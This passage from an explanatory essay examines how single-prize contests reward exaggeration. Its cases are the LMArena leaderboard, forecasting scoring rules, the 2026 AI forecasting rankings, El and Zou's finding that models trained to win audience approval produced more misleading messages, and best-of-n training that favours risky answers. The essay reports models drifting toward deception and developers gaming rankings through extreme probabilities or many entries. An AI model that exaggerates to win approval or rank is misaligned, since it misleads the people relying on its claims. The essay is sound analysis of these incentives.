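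Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena said that every company may test several versions, and promised that if a company tested more than 10 in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The software developer Simon Willison thought the Arena's first public reply missed the main point, that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the ranking. Publishing all the scores would let readers see whether the winner came from a strong group or was one lucky result among many.

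### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

Forecasting contests usually score predictions with a rule that rewards honesty on average. The penalty under one such rule is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.22 for saying 80%.

A prize for first place changes this. Suppose ten forecasters face ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance of "yes". If everyone says 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning the tie. If one forecaster instead says 80% every time, they come first whenever at least eight answers are "yes", which happens 38% of the time. Switching to 80% makes them slightly less accurate on average but almost four times as likely to win. Saying 100% would give them only a 15% chance of winning, because at least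 nine answers would have to be "yes".

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan, 2021) describes two contests that avoid this problem. In the first, honesty is always the best strategy, and the most accurate forecaster is more likely to win than anyone else. The second almost certainly identifies the best forecaster if there are enough questions, but honesty is the best strategy only for forecasters who believe the events are independent.

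A lottery shows how honesty and a single prize can go together. Let each forecaster's score on a question be 1 minus the penalty, and draw the winner with these chances:

chance of winning = 1/*n* + (own score − average score of the others)/*n*

This chance rises linearly with the forecaster's own score, so the forecaster has no reason to gamble. With one question and nine honest rivals, saying 80% instead of 70% lowers the chance of winning from 10% to 9.9%. The drawback is that greater accuracy raises the chance only slightly. A forecaster whose expected score is 0.05 higher than everyone else's wins only 10.5% of the time.

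These incentives apply to both human forecasters and people who build forecasting bots. A developer who wants to win a contest can program a bot to make its probabilities more extreme, or enter many bots and hope that one gets lucky. A high finish doesn't show whether either happened. One could check for exaggeration by testing, for example, whether events the bot called 90% likely happened 90% of the time.

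### What the 2026 forecasting rankings show

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). No AI had won it before. As late as August 20, a bot was first but people were second and third (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

In a separate comparison that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The individual ranking for summer 2026 seems to favor people, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

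The results are compatible because the cup ranked the best individual performances in an open field, while the team comparison measured the average margin between two selected groups. In the example with 50 copies of each system, a copy of A came first 90% of the time even though B was better on average. Two top places are therefore good evidence that some AI systems can compete with the best people, but weaker evidence that AI systems are generally better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes cautiously that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top people on traditional questions.

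A bot's exact rank among other bots means even less. According to Metaculus, the top ten bots in the spring tournament had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so the gap between first and tenth was smaller than the uncertainty in a typical top-ten bot's score. More than 270 bots took part in the summer. If that many bots were equally skilled and their scores were as uncertain as in the spring, luck alone would put the winner's score about 6 points above its true level.

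Rank also doesn't show the size of a lead. Someone deciding which bot to use would learn more from its average score over several seasons, the uncertainty in that average and the number of other bots its maker entered.

### Models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for approval. Each model wrote two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning text. In one method, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think.

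The training helped modestly. The largest gain was in social media, where the trained version of Alibaba's Qwen model won 57.5% of comparisons with the original. In a separate test, real people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But the models also became less honest in most cases, despite instructions to stick to the facts. The table shows the percentage of messages that another AI model judged misleading, before training and after training with audience predictions.

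| Model and message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, campaign statements | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media posts | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches became misleading about 57% more often, but its win rate hardly changed.

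The experiment shows that selecting winners can favor exaggeration, but it doesn't show that the models developed a preference for risk. A false claim carried no risk in training because the simulated audience could not check it and nobody penalized the model afterward. A seller who used such a model might face lawsuits and lose customers, but the contest did not include those consequences.

### Risky answers and a taste for risk

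When a developer runs a model 100 times and keeps the best answer, that answer may come from a very unusual approach. This selection doesn't change the model, so it can't give the model a preference for anything. Training on the best of several attempts does change the model. Walder and Karkhanis trained models this way, and the models kept giving more varied answers on new problems, even when only one try counted. The habit was lasting, although it weakened when training went back to rewarding single tries.

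The habit could be narrow. A model that tries unusual proofs may still recommend insurance, refuse a bad bet or avoid a dangerous command. Neither experiment on best-of-several training measured such choices. To test whether the model has a general preference for risk, researchers would have to offer it gambles unrelated to its training, allow only one try, and impose a real penalty for failure within the task.

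There is even less evidence that such training produces a concern for status. The reward in these experiments depended on whether a group of attempts contained a right answer, and the model needed no information about its rank. El and Zou's models learned from winning texts, but they could succeed by writing what the audience liked, without a preference for outranking others.

Trading contests and games between AI agents could provide a more direct test. As in the experiments on people, researchers would have to separate the effect of rank from that of the prize, by changing only an agent's displayed rank and keeping its bets and rewards the same. Even then, a language model might gamble when it is behind because it has learned from human writing about people who do. To separate that from the effect of selection, researchers could train one copy of a model to maximize its average score and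 another to finish first, then give both the test.
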